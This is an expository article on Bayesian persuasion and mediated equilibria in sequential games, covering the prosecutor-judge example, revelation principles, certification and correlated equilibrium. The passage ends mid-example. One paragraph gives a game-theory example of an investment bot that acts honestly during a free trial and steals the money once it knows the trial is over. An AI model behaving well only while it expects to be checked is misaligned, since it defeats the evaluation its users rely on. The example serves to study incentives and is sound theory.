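# Bayesian persuasion in sequential games: how a mediator's information and memory shape what players do

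## Persuasion, game trees and memory: the background

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influence through information alone. One party has, or can arrange to produce, facts that bear on someone else's decision. It cannot pay the decision-maker, punish her or decide for her, but it can commit in advance to a rule for which message to send in which circumstances. She sees the rule and draws the correct inferences from the message she receives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the standard model and showed that the party who writes the rule can still gain a good deal.

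Their model has one decision-maker and one message. A game played over several moves may have many players, and the persuader may talk to each of them in private when her turn comes. What the persuader learns in an early conversation could be useful in a later one, so how much it can get the players to do depends on what it remembers.

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in their survey *Information Design*, prefer to call this party the "information designer" and note that earlier work used "sender", "mediator", "principal" and "mechanism designer". "Mediator" suits a party that communicates with several players, and it also works when there is only one receiver.

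### One receiver, one message

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the state of the world, ω, is one of finitely many possibilities. The mediator and the receiver share a prior, μ₀, where μ₀(ω) is the probability they both assign to state ω before play begins. The receiver chooses an action a, which gives her a payoff of u(a, ω) and the mediator a payoff of v(a, ω). Both payoffs can depend on the state as well as the action.

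1. The mediator chooses a signalling rule π, which fixes the probability π(s | ω) of sending message s when the state is ω. The receiver sees the rule.
2. Chance draws the state, and the mediator sends a message according to the rule.
3. The receiver reads the message, works out a new belief (her posterior) by Bayes's rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. If two actions tie, she takes the one the mediator prefers.

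The posterior after message s is

μ_s(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ_ω′ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′).

The mediator commits to the rule in step 1 and cannot change it after learning the facts. Without this commitment, a prosecutor would report guilt every time and the judge would ignore the reports. The commitment also means that the receiver faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty and doesn't need to second-guess anyone.

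The mediator need not know the state, as long as the messages can depend on the state. Bergemann and Morris point out that a prosecutor may never learn whether the defendant is guilty, but he can still set up an investigation whose results differ for the guilty and the innocent. What the messages can depend on also matters in games with several moves.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor is the mediator and a judge is the receiver. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5 (at exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and is assumed to convict). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

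If he reports nothing, the judge acquits everyone, since 0.3 is below 0.5. If he runs an investigation that settles the matter completely, she convicts the guilty and nobody else, which is 30 percent of defendants. His best rule beats both. It always produces the message "guilty" when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it produces "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Multiplying through by the prior gives the share of all cases in each cell:

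| | Message "guilty" | Message "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant guilty | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Defendant innocent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

When the judge hears "guilty", she computes the probability of guilt as 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 and convicts. When she hears "innocent", she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent, even though she makes no mistake in her reasoning. The prosecutor has put as many innocent defendants in the "guilty" group as he can, because with any more the posterior would fall below 0.5 and the judge would acquit everyone.

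The judge gains nothing from the arrangement. Her verdict is right in 0.30 + 0.40 = 70 percent of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

Bayes's rule requires the judge's posteriors to average out to the prior. Here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so the prosecutor can produce any spread of posteriors with the right average by choosing a suitable signalling rule.

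### Why recommendations are enough

The model allows messages of any kind, such as the lab reports, witness lists and expert opinions that real investigations produce. But the mediator loses nothing by sending only recommendations, meaning messages that name an action, so long as the receiver is willing to follow them. This makes it feasible to search for the best rule, since only rules that send recommendations need to be considered.

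Suppose the prosecutor's investigation has three possible results. "Strong evidence" turns up in 10 percent of cases and leaves the judge 90 percent sure of guilt. "Weak evidence" turns up in 42 percent and leaves her exactly 50 percent sure. In the remaining 48 percent, the defendant is cleared. (Her average belief is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0 = 0.3, which must equal her prior.) The judge convicts on either kind of evidence, so the prosecutor could replace both results with a single message, "convict". On hearing it, she would believe the defendant guilty with probability 0.30/0.52, about 58 percent, and would still convict. The same argument works in general. If an action is best for the receiver after each of several messages, it is also best when she knows only that one of them arrived, because her expected payoff from any action is then an average of its expected payoffs after each message. The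 prosecutor can therefore merge all the messages that lead to the same action without changing who is convicted.

Theorists call this argument a revelation principle. The example also shows how a poorly designed investigation loses convictions. "Strong evidence" leaves the judge surer than she needs to be, so the conviction rate is 52 percent when it could have been 60.

What remains is to say when the receiver will follow a recommendation. Write σ(a | ω) for the probability that the mediator recommends a in state ω. The obedience constraint is that, for every action a that the mediator recommends and every alternative a′,

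Σ_ω μ₀(ω) σ(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(a′, ω)] ≥ 0.

Dividing the left-hand side by the total probability of recommending a gives the receiver's expected gain from obeying rather than switching to a′, given what she learns from the recommendation. The division does not change the sign, so one can leave it out.

Let y be the probability that the prosecutor recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty, and x the probability when he is innocent. The judge obeys "convict" if 0.3y − 0.7x ≥ 0 and obeys "acquit" if 0.7(1 − x) − 0.3(1 − y) ≥ 0. The prosecutor wants to maximize 0.3y + 0.7x. He sets y = 1, the first condition limits x to at most 3/7, and the second then holds strictly. The objective and both conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can solve larger cases as linear programs.

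The receiver may have information of her own, which reduces the mediator's influence. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, recast the prosecutor as a bank regulator who wants a depositor not to run. The bank is as likely to be solvent as insolvent. Staying pays the depositor y if the bank is solvent and −1 if not, and running pays 0. With y = 0.9 and a depositor who knows nothing, the regulator can hold the chance of a run on an insolvent bank down to 10 percent, with no runs on a solvent one. If the depositor has a private tip that is right 70 percent of the time, and the regulator sees it too, the lowest achievable chance of a run on an insolvent bank rises to 43 percent by their formula, because a depositor with a bad tip is harder to persuade to stay.

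Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the one-receiver problem by choosing the receiver's posterior about the state. They note that part of this method fails when several receivers care about one another's actions and get private messages, because a receiver's belief about the state no longer determines what she does. For example, a bidder in an auction with a given belief about the prize will bid differently if she thinks her rivals are well informed.

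Recommendations must still be obedient with several players, but player i now weighs hers against the alternatives while averaging over what the mediator may have told the others as well as over the state. Bergemann and Morris call a rule that satisfies all these constraints a Bayes correlated equilibrium when the mediator can condition on the state and on everything the players know. They illustrate the use of private messages with a government that wants two firms to invest. If each firm profits from the other's investment, the best scheme tells both the same thing. The government does better with private recommendations if one firm's investment hurts the other, because these can make it as rare as possible for both to invest when times are bad. With several players, the equivalence with recommendations also requires that they play the equilibrium the mediator wants when there is more than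 one, a condition that hardly matters for one receiver.

### Games as trees

All of this happens at a single moment. Game theorists model play over time as an extensive-form game, which is a tree. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard definition. Play starts at the root and moves along branches. At each point, or node, either one player chooses an action or chance draws one with known probabilities. Each path ends in a leaf, where every player receives a payoff.

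A player often does not know which node of the tree she is at. An information set is a group of nodes, all belonging to one player, that she cannot tell apart when she has to move. She must have the same actions available at every node in the group, because otherwise she could use the available actions to tell the nodes apart. The prosecutor's case, with the prosecutor removed, is about the smallest example. Chance draws "guilty" or "innocent", which leads to two nodes that belong to the judge and lie in one information set. She picks "convict" or "acquit", so the tree has four leaves.

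A pure strategy is a plan that names one action for each of a player's information sets. A player with a mixed strategy draws a pure strategy at random before the game starts and sticks to it. A player with a behavioural strategy draws an action at random at each information set she reaches, independently of her earlier draws.

Whether this difference matters depends on the player's memory. A player has perfect recall if, within each of her information sets, every node follows the same sequence of her own earlier information sets and actions. She then never confuses two positions that she could tell apart by remembering her own past. If the condition fails for any of her information sets, she has imperfect recall.

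*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a player who goes left or right and has forgotten which by her next move. Suppose her second choice is also between left and right, and she wants to go the same way both times, with each direction equally likely. She can do this with a mixed strategy, by tossing a coin beforehand and committing to "left, left" or "right, right". No behavioural strategy works, because if she goes left with probability p the first time and q the second, her moves differ with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is zero only when p and q are both 0 or both 1, in which case her direction is no longer random. With perfect recall, a behavioural strategy would work, because she could toss a coin at the first move and repeat that move at the second. Kuhn's theorem (1953) shows more generally that, for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy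 that produces the same probabilities over leaves, and vice versa.

Letting a forgetful player draw a plan before play makes sense if she represents a team. Carminati and colleagues show that, for their purposes, she is equivalent to a team whose members share a goal, see different things and cannot talk during play. Such a team can agree on a plan beforehand. The assumption seems unreasonable for one person with a poor memory, because someone who can't remember which way she went may not remember which plan she drew either. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) raises this objection and treats behavioural strategies as the natural choice for forgetful players.

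A forgetful mediator is easier to picture as an office with a separate clerk for each player. Before play begins, the office draws one set of instructions at random and gives every clerk a sealed copy. The clerks don't hear each other's conversations. The mediator can therefore forget what it learned from one player and still coordinate its recommendations to several players.

### Whose memory varies

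A player has imperfect information when she cannot see what someone else, or chance, has done, and imperfect recall when she has forgotten something she once knew. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) separate the effects of the two in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*. In one of their games, the player's expected utility is at most 2/3. If she remembers everything she once knew, but learns nothing else, the maximum rises to 3/2. If she can also see a chance event that was hidden from her all along, it rises to 2, but this further gain comes from new information rather than memory.

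In the persuasion problem, too, a mediator may do badly either because it forgets or because it never saw the relevant fact. To keep players' forgetting from affecting the comparison, the players have perfect recall throughout, and only the mediator's memory varies. Zhang and Sandholm (2022) use this setup in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*. They also assume everyone can count moves, so no player passes through the same information set twice without noticing.

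The players are held fixed because changing a player's memory changes her incentives, sometimes for the worse. In another example from Berker and colleagues, Alice can entrust a little money to an investment bot, which first goes through a free trial. If the bot cheats in the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over behaves honestly both times, because cheating is too likely to get it caught early. A bot with perfect recall behaves honestly during the trial and then steals the money. Alice anticipates this and declines to invest, so both end up worse off than with the forgetful bot. If the mediator's memory and the players' memories changed together, the effect of the mediator's memory would be hard to separate from effects like this one.

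Zhang and Sandholm describe the mediator's memory in terms of transcripts, where a transcript is the sequence of messages that the mediator and one player have exchanged. A perfect-recall mediator remembers its transcripts with all players and anything it has observed itself. An imperfect-recall mediator, when it speaks to a player, has only its transcript with that player. Zhang and Sandholm observe that both give reasonable notions of persuasion in a game tree. The imperfect-recall version corresponds to notions of correlated equilibrium that theorists had studied for years. It also has a practical advantage, according to Berker and colleagues, because a mediator that forgets can protect what players tell it in confidence.

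Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, stress that when a game is played over time, a mediator can inform players about one another's past moves as well as about the state of the world. This requires a game with moves worth reporting, but a simpler game is enough to isolate the effect of memory.

### A witness and a judge

In this version of the prosecutor's case, a witness moves before the judge. Chance makes the defendant guilty with probability 0.3. The witness knows whether he is guilty, so her two nodes lie in separate information sets. Her only legal action at each node is to step down. The judge then convicts or acquits. The judge has not heard the witness and cannot tell the guilty case from the innocent one, so both of her nodes lie in a single information set. As before, the judge gets 1 for a just verdict and the mediator gets 1 for a conviction.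 The witness always gets 0.

Zhang and Sandholm use forced moves, which have only one option, to fix when a player learns something and when the mediator can hear about it. Here the forced move brings the witness's knowledge into the game at a definite time. Because she has only one option, she cannot disobey or affect the result.

The mediator speaks to each woman privately just before she moves. It has no investigators of its own, but it has what Zhang and Sandholm call an information advantage, meaning that it learns the information set of whoever is about to move without having to ask. It therefore learns whether the defendant is guilty when the witness's turn comes. It also learns the judge's information set on her turn, but that set contains both possibilities, so the mediator learns nothing about guilt from it.

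The mediator learns the truth in one conversation and needs it in the next, with a different person, the judge. What it can tell the judge therefore depends on what it still remembers. If it could speak to the judge at the moment it learned the truth, its problem would be the same as the prosecutor's.

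## A mediator that remembers everything: persuasion from communication equilibrium

In the witness and judge game, a mediator that remembers everything can use what it learned from the witness when it talks to the judge. Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson developed the theory of such a mediator in two 1986 papers, *An Approach to Communication Equilibria* and *Multistage Games with Communication*. Their mediator knows only what the players tell it, and the players may lie. A persuader has the facts without relying on anyone's honesty, so we can get persuasion from Forges and Myerson's theory by giving the mediator those facts.

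### Reports and recommendations

In *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) lay out the model that Forges and Myerson share. Play runs over a fixed number of periods, each with four steps.

1. Each player privately observes a signal, which may depend on all earlier signals and actions.
2. Each player sends the mediator a private report.
3. The mediator sends each player a private message.
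4. Each player chooses an action.

The mediator commits in advance to a mediation plan, a rule that determines the current messages from all the reports so far. A report from one player in the first period can affect what another player hears in the fifth. The players can talk only to the mediator. In the simplest arrangement, each player reports the action she has just taken and the signal she has just seen, and the mediator sends her a message naming an action.

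A communication equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with this mediator. Given the mediation plan and the other players' behaviour, no player can gain by changing what she reports, what she does, or both. In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, the players do not talk to the mediator, as *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) explains, and the mediator only tells each of them what to play.

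The condition is easiest to write down for a game with a single round. Player i has private information t_i, known as her type. Let t be the list of everyone's types and q(t) its probability, and let σ(a | t) be the probability that the mediator recommends the list of actions a when the players report t. The subscript −i stands for everyone except player i. The mediator's rule is a communication equilibrium if, for every player i and every type t_i,

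Σ q(t) σ(a | t) u_i(t, a) ≥ Σ q(t) σ(a | r(t_i), t_−i) u_i(t, c(a_i), a_−i),

where both sums run over the other players' types and over all lists of actions. On the left, player i reports her true type and obeys. On the right, she reports r(t_i) instead of t_i and plays c(a_i) when the mediator recommends a_i. The inequality must hold for every reporting rule r combined with every action rule c.

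The combinations matter because a player can sometimes gain by both lying and disobeying, even when doing only one of them would not help. Makris and Renou give an example. Player 1 chooses T or B. Player 2, who does not see this choice, then chooses L or R. Each cell gives player 1's payoff followed by player 2's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the mediator recommends T to player 1 and then asks her what she played. It recommends L to player 2 if player 1 answers "T", and R if she answers "B". Player 1 gets 2 if she plays T and reports it truthfully, 1 if she plays B and reports it truthfully, and 0 if she plays T but reports B. But she gets 3 if she plays B and reports T. Player 2 can work this out and will not follow a recommendation to play L.

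Other mediation plans do no better in this game. Player 1's payoff from B is exactly 1 higher than from T, whichever action player 2 takes, and the mediator learns her choice only from her own report. She therefore always plays B, and player 2's best reply is R. Makris and Renou point out that this is the only communication equilibrium outcome, and it gives each player a payoff of 1.

### The mediator as an added player

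Zhang and Sandholm extend this idea to game trees. They turn an n-player game into a larger one, the mediator-augmented game, in which the mediator is player n + 1. A position in the larger game specifies the current position in the original tree, the transcripts so far, and which of three stages the current move has reached.

1. Reveal. The player whose turn it is observes her information set. She then names an information set to the mediator, truthfully or not, or stays silent.
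2. Recommend. The mediator, which remembers its transcripts with all players, names an action that is available at the information set she claimed.
3. Act. The player takes any action available at her true information set, whether or not the mediator recommended it.

Chance moves involve no communication. A player cannot make a claim that contradicts her own transcript. If she last claimed to be at information set I and the mediator recommended action a, her next claim must be an information set that she could reach by taking a at I. If her true information set doesn't meet this condition, she can either falsely claim one that does or stay silent.

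A player who stays silent gets no recommendation then or at any later move. One reason is that different information sets can offer different actions, so a mediator that does not know which one a player has reached may be unable to name an action she can take. The mediator still remembers the silence and may change what it recommends to other players.

Once one player has lied, stayed silent or disobeyed, the augmented game forces everyone else to be honest and obedient until the end. This restriction is harmless because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time. It also makes the augmented game much smaller, because with at most one deviator, each position is determined by a position in the original tree and what the deviator has claimed and heard. The number of positions therefore grows at most in proportion to the size of the original tree times the number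 of sequences of information sets and actions the players can go through. A tree with a branch for every possible set of transcripts could be exponentially larger.

In the witness and judge game, the witness says "guilty", says "innocent" or stays silent at her reveal stage. Unless she was silent, the mediator recommends that she step down. She then steps down. The judge's reveal stage is trivial because the judge has only one information set and so has nothing to lie about. The mediator then recommends a verdict, and the judge obeys or disobeys.

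When the judge's turn comes, there are six possible positions, because the defendant is either guilty or innocent and the witness can have sent any of three messages. The witness's message lets the mediator narrow these to two, but it cannot tell those two apart. If the witness is honest, however, the mediator learns from her message whether the defendant is guilty. It can then use the prosecutor's best rule, and the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants. The witness gets 0 whatever happens, so she gains nothing by lying.

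Zhang and Sandholm call a player's strategy direct if she always reports her true information set and always follows the recommendation. Write d_i for player i's direct strategy, d for everyone's, and m for a strategy of the mediator. The mediator chooses m to maximize its own expected payoff when the players use d, subject to the condition that

u_i(m, e_i, d_−i) ≤ u_i(m, d)

for every player i and every other strategy e_i that she could use. This is a linear program once one writes the strategies in a suitable form.

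### Why honest reports are enough

The revelation principle for communication equilibrium lets us consider only direct schemes, in which everyone tells the mediator everything. For any communication equilibrium, even one in which players speak in code, give vague answers or randomize their reports, there is a direct one with the same probabilities over the leaves of the tree.

Sugaya and Wolitzky credit Forges with establishing the principle for multistage games. They describe her proof, and the later ones they know of, as convincing but informal, and they supply a formal proof. They also show that the principle can fail if players must behave sensibly even after events that should never happen.

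Each player gets a personal device that handles her communication. In Zhang and Sandholm's version, the device works as follows at each of her moves.

1. The player tells the device her information set.
2. The device works out what message she would have sent to the original mediator from that information set, randomizing if she would have randomized, and passes it on.
3. The original mediator replies.
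4. The device works out which action she would have taken after this reply, again randomizing if necessary, and recommends that action to her.

If she tells the device something inconsistent with her earlier reports and recommendations, it sends nothing more to her or to the original mediator. The new mediator consists of the original mediator and all the devices.

For example, suppose the witness originally answers "yes" whenever the defendant is guilty and with probability 3/7 when he is innocent. The mediator repeats her answer to the judge, who convicts on "yes". In the direct version, the witness tells her device the truth and the device randomizes. The judge hears "convict" in exactly the cases where she used to hear "yes", so the verdict probabilities are unchanged, but the mediator now knows the truth.

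Nobody gains a new way to cheat. Anything that a player can achieve by lying to her device or ignoring its advice, she could have achieved in the original game by running a copy of the device in her head, feeding it the same lies and ignoring it in the same way. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, express this with a function f_i for each player, which they call a simulator. Let m and g be the strategies of the mediator and the players in the original equilibrium, and let m* be the new mediator. The function f_i turns any strategy e_i that player i might use with the new mediator into a strategy with the same payoffs in the original game, and it turns honesty and obedience into g_i. Therefore

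u_i(m*, e_i, d_−i) = u_i(m, f_i(e_i), g_−i) ≤ u_i(m, g) = u_i(m*, d).

The inequality in the middle holds because g was an equilibrium. The whole line shows that no alternative e_i beats honesty and obedience.

The revelation principle is also useful for proving impossibility. Suppose the witness is instead a friend of the defendant and gets 1 if the judge acquits and 0 if the judge convicts. Let y be the probability of conviction after the report "guilty" and x the probability after "innocent". The friend sends whichever report makes conviction less likely, so she reports honestly in both cases only if x = y. But the judge obeys a recommendation to convict only if 0.3y ≥ 0.7x, which together with x = y implies x = y = 0. The judge therefore acquits everyone. No other way of questioning the witness can help, since any scheme that convicted someone would have a direct version that convicted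 him too.

### Players who can prove what they know

So far a player could claim anything that fitted her earlier messages. In practice, some claims need evidence that only some people have, such as a receipt or a medical record. Forges and Frédéric Koessler introduced certification equilibria to model this in games where the players act once. Zhang and Sandholm extend them to game trees by specifying, for each information set I, the set S_I of messages that a player at I can send, which always includes the truth and silence. A certification equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium of the game with a mediator in which a player at I can send only messages in S_I. If every S_I contains every message, it is a communication equilibrium.

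The revelation principle now needs an extra assumption, the nested range condition. It requires that if a player at information set I′ can claim to be at I, then she can also send every message she could have sent from I. In symbols, if I ∈ S_I′, then S_I ⊆ S_I′.

To see what goes wrong when the condition fails, imagine a venue that wants to admit people aged 17 and 18 but nobody aged 16. Every visitor wants to get in. A mediator talks to each visitor and tells the doorman, who has no stake in the decision, whether to let her in. Visitors aged 16 and 17 can pass for one year older than they are, but no more. This violates the condition, because a 16-year-old can pass for 17 but not for 18, even though a 17-year-old can pass for 18.

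If the mediator insists on honest answers, it cannot admit 17-year-olds without admitting 16-year-olds, who would all claim to be 17. But it can tell the doorman to admit only people who claim to be 18. The venue then gets exactly what it wants, because the 17-year-olds can get in by lying about their age, while the 16-year-olds cannot claim to be 18.

The device in the proof breaks down at this point. If a 17-year-old tells her device her true age, it sends "18", as she would have done herself. A 16-year-old can therefore tell her device that she is 17 and have it send "18", which she could never have sent herself. The nested range condition rules this out by ensuring that players can obtain from the device only messages they could have sent themselves. Zhang and Sandholm cite Green and Laffont for an example of an outcome that no direct mediator can achieve when the condition fails. Their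 method still finds the best direct equilibrium in such cases, but a scheme like the venue's may be better.

Communication equilibrium satisfies the condition trivially, since every player can send every message. The opposite extreme, which Zhang and Sandholm call full certification, also satisfies it. There, a player at I can send only I or stay silent, so she can withhold the truth but cannot lie.

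Full certification makes a big difference to the defendant's friend, because in each case she can now only tell the truth or stay silent. Let z be the probability of conviction after silence. She will tell the truth as long as y ≤ z and x ≤ z. The mediator can set z = 1, so that silence leads to certain conviction, and use the prosecutor's best rule for the two honest reports, with y = 1 and x = 3/7. If the defendant is innocent, the friend strictly prefers to report, since this gives him a 4/7 chance of acquittal. If he is guilty, he is convicted whether she reports or stays silent. The judge again convicts 60 percent of defendants.

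The judge goes along with this because she expects the friend to report, so a recommendation to convict still leaves her 50 percent sure of guilt. If the friend did stay silent, the judge would still hear "convict" and would not know that anything unusual had happened. The threat works because the mediator has committed to carrying it out.

However, a mediator cannot always punish silence. Suppose the witness wants to discredit the court and gets 1 for an unjust verdict and 0 for a just one. If she knows that the defendant is guilty, she wants an acquittal and will report this only if y ≤ z. If she knows that he is innocent, she wants a conviction and will report this only if x ≥ z. Together these give y ≤ x. The judge's obedience constraint still requires 0.3y ≥ 0.7x, so both probabilities must be zero and the judge acquits everyone. The mediator cannot tell from her silence which verdict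 she wants, so it cannot punish her by recommending the other one.

### Removing the reports

Persuasion takes the last step and removes the player's choice of what to tell the mediator. A mediator with an information advantage needs no reports, and Zhang and Sandholm note that the advantage is equivalent to forcing the players to report truthfully. In the single-round inequality above, r(t_i) must now equal t_i, which leaves

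Σ q(t) σ(a | t) u_i(t, a) ≥ Σ q(t) σ(a | t) u_i(t, c(a_i), a_−i)

for every action rule c. The honesty constraints have disappeared and only the obedience constraints remain. With one player who has no private information, and a mediator that knows a state ω, the same reasoning gives the obedience constraint of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

In a game tree, a perfect-recall persuasion scheme is a strategy for a mediator that has perfect recall, an information advantage and possibly private information. Under the scheme, no player can gain by disobeying the mediator if the others obey.

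This condition covers entire plans of disobedience, because a player may accept a loss at one move to gain at a later one. If she disobeys and then moves again, perfect recall means that her new information set reflects what she did earlier. The mediator then learns of her disobedience and can stop advising her. If she never moves again, it may not find out. Zhang and Sandholm stress that information advantage does not mean perfect information. The mediator learns what a player or chance has done only when another player who has observed it comes to move.

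When the mediator has information advantage, the witness's preferences no longer matter. She has only one legal action and no control over what the mediator learns, so only the judge's obedience constraint can limit the mediator. The mediator gets the judge to convict 60 percent of defendants. The table gives the best conviction rate for a mediator with perfect recall in each case so far.

| What the witness wants | Communication equilibrium (she can lie) | Full certification (she can only withhold) | Persuasion (she has no say) |
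|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| An acquittal | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| An unjust verdict | 0% | 0% | 60% |

In every game, the rates never fall from left to right, because each step removes some of the players' ways to deviate without changing what happens when they are honest and obedient. Players who didn't want to deviate from a scheme before still won't when they have fewer ways to do so. The mediator can therefore do at least as well under full certification as under communication equilibrium, and at least as well with an information advantage as under full certification.

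The table also shows that a lack of conviction in the lower rows is unrelated to memory. The mediator remembers everything the witness tells it in all nine cases, but in the three where it achieves nothing, it never obtains her information.

### Facts that no player knows

Information advantage covers only what the players know, but a persuader may also have private information, as a prosecutor does if only he has seen the results of a forensic test. Zhang and Sandholm give two ways to include it. One is to change the mediator's own information sets in the augmented game so that it can distinguish positions by what it has observed. The other is to add a dummy player who observes the facts and reports them to the mediator. She receives the same payoff whatever happens, so honest reporting is a best response for her. The first method keeps the game smaller, while the second lets theorists treat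 persuasion as a special case of communication equilibrium and use existing results.

The original witness is a dummy player of this kind. Adding her to the judge's problem gives the mediator the same information that the investigation in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could use.

Makris and Renou use a dummy player to prove a more general result. They ask what could happen in a multistage game if the players received extra information, which may concern the state of the world, one another's earlier signals or one another's past actions. For any such arrangement, they construct a game in which a dummy player observes everything and reports it to a mediator of Forges and Myerson's type. The mediator then sends the other players exactly the extra signals they would have received. This is a game with communication, so the ordinary revelation principle applies, and the signals can be replaced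 with recommendations. To find what could happen under every possible way of informing the players, it is therefore enough to find which recommendations they would obey.

Their dummy also sees every action as soon as a player takes it, so their mediator knows more than one that has only an information advantage. It can do anything that Forges and Myerson's mediator can do, because it can act as if it knew only what the players would honestly report. Every outcome of a communication equilibrium is therefore also an outcome of a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The game with actions T and B shows that the reverse is false. In that game, player 1 cannot mislead their mediator by playing B and reporting T, because it sees her action.

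The dummy construction depends on exact indifference. A player whose payoff never changes has no reason to lie or to tell the truth, so we have to assume that she is truthful. If speaking to the mediator lowered her payoff even slightly, she would stay silent, and the mediator could not get her to speak, because its recommendations do not affect her. Zhang and Sandholm observe that direct equilibria may not exist when players dislike revealing information, and that payments can restore them. For persuasion, this is a reason to regard the dummy as a mathematical convenience, since a mediator that observes the facts itself does not need anyone to report them.

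### The reverse case: mechanism design

Mechanism design reverses these roles. The players hold the information, and the mediator, which has none, chooses the outcome. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a single-item auction. Each bidder privately learns how much the item is worth to her and reports a value, which may be false. The seller has committed in advance to a rule that determines the winner and the price from the reports. The winner gets her true value minus the price, the others get 0, and the seller gets the price.

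The bidders take no action after the seller applies the rule, so they have no recommendation to disobey and only the honesty constraints remain. Suppose there is one buyer, who values the item at 1 or 3 with equal probability and can decline to take part. A seller who knew her value could charge exactly that and would earn 2 on average. A seller who has to ask cannot do this, because a buyer with value 3 would say 1. He can earn 1 by selling to both types at a price of 1, or an average of 1.5 by setting the price at 3 and selling half the time, which is the best he can do. He earns 0.5 less than the informed seller only because he has to make honesty worthwhile for the buyer.

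In persuasion, the mediator knows the facts but has to make obedience worthwhile, which is why the prosecutor cannot obtain a conviction every time. Zhang and Sandholm distinguish persuasion from mechanism design by which side can commit. In mechanism design the side that acts can commit, while in persuasion the side with the information can.

Both fit into the same augmented game once it includes dummy players, who have no stake in the outcome. A dummy can give the mediator information by observing facts and reporting them. A dummy can also let the mediator act by carrying out its recommendations, such as making or collecting payments. In a general communication equilibrium, players know things the mediator does not and take actions it cannot control, so there are both honesty and obedience constraints.

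## A mediator that remembers only the current conversation: persuasion from correlated equilibrium

A mediator that remembers everything can pass information from one player to another. In 1974 Robert Aumann described a mediator that has no information to pass on but can still help players do better by privately telling each of them what to do, which coordinates their actions. The result is a correlated equilibrium, and the imperfect-recall notion of persuasion is based on it.

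### Coordination without information

*'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) retells one of Aumann's examples. Two players choose at the same time. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks (Top, Left), (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left), each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only her own part. If player 1 hears "Top", she thinks player 2 is equally likely to play Left or Right. Her average payoff is 4 from Top, 3.5 from Bottom and 1.5 from Middle, so she obeys. If she hears "Bottom", she knows that player 2 will play Left, and Bottom is her best reply. The game is symmetric, so player 2 obeys too, and each of them gets 5 on average. The best Nash equilibrium gives each only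 14/3, about 4.67, and choosing between Nash equilibria by a public coin toss would not give them both 5.

In general, let p(a) be the probability that the mediator recommends the list of actions a. The players obey if, for every player i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i,

Σ p(a_i, a_−i) [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' actions. This is the judge's obedience constraint with other people's actions in place of the state of the world.

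Moulin and Vial weakened the condition in 1978. Forges and Ray give their example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), which gives each player a payoff of 3. They would each get 4 on average if the mediator picked one of the three diagonal cells at random and they obeyed, but they would not obey. For instance, if the mediator told player 1 to play Bottom, player 1 would know that player 2 was about to play Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2.

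Now suppose each player must decide in advance whether to let the mediator choose for her, and gets no recommendation if she declines. If player 2 has accepted, player 1 gets 4 by accepting and at most 8/3 by choosing an action herself. Both therefore accept. Theorists call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. It works because a player who accepts must follow every recommendation, including those she would rather ignore.

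### Whole plans or single moves

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a sequential game, the mediator draws a plan for every player and tells each player her whole plan before the game starts. In 2008 Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which a player hears each recommended move only when she reaches the information set where it applies. If she disobeys, she gets no more recommendations. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, point out that because of this threat, and because the player doesn't know the rest of her plan, the best EFCE gives the players at least as high a total payoff as any normal-form correlated equilibrium.

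A game about a password shows the value of this ignorance. A job applicant is qualified with probability 1/2, and only she knows whether she is. She puts on a red or a blue badge and meets an employer, who sees the badge and either hires her or turns her away. She gets 1 if he hires her and 0 if he doesn't. He gets 1 for hiring a qualified applicant or turning away an unqualified one, and 0 for a mistake. The mediator wants him to be right as often as possible.

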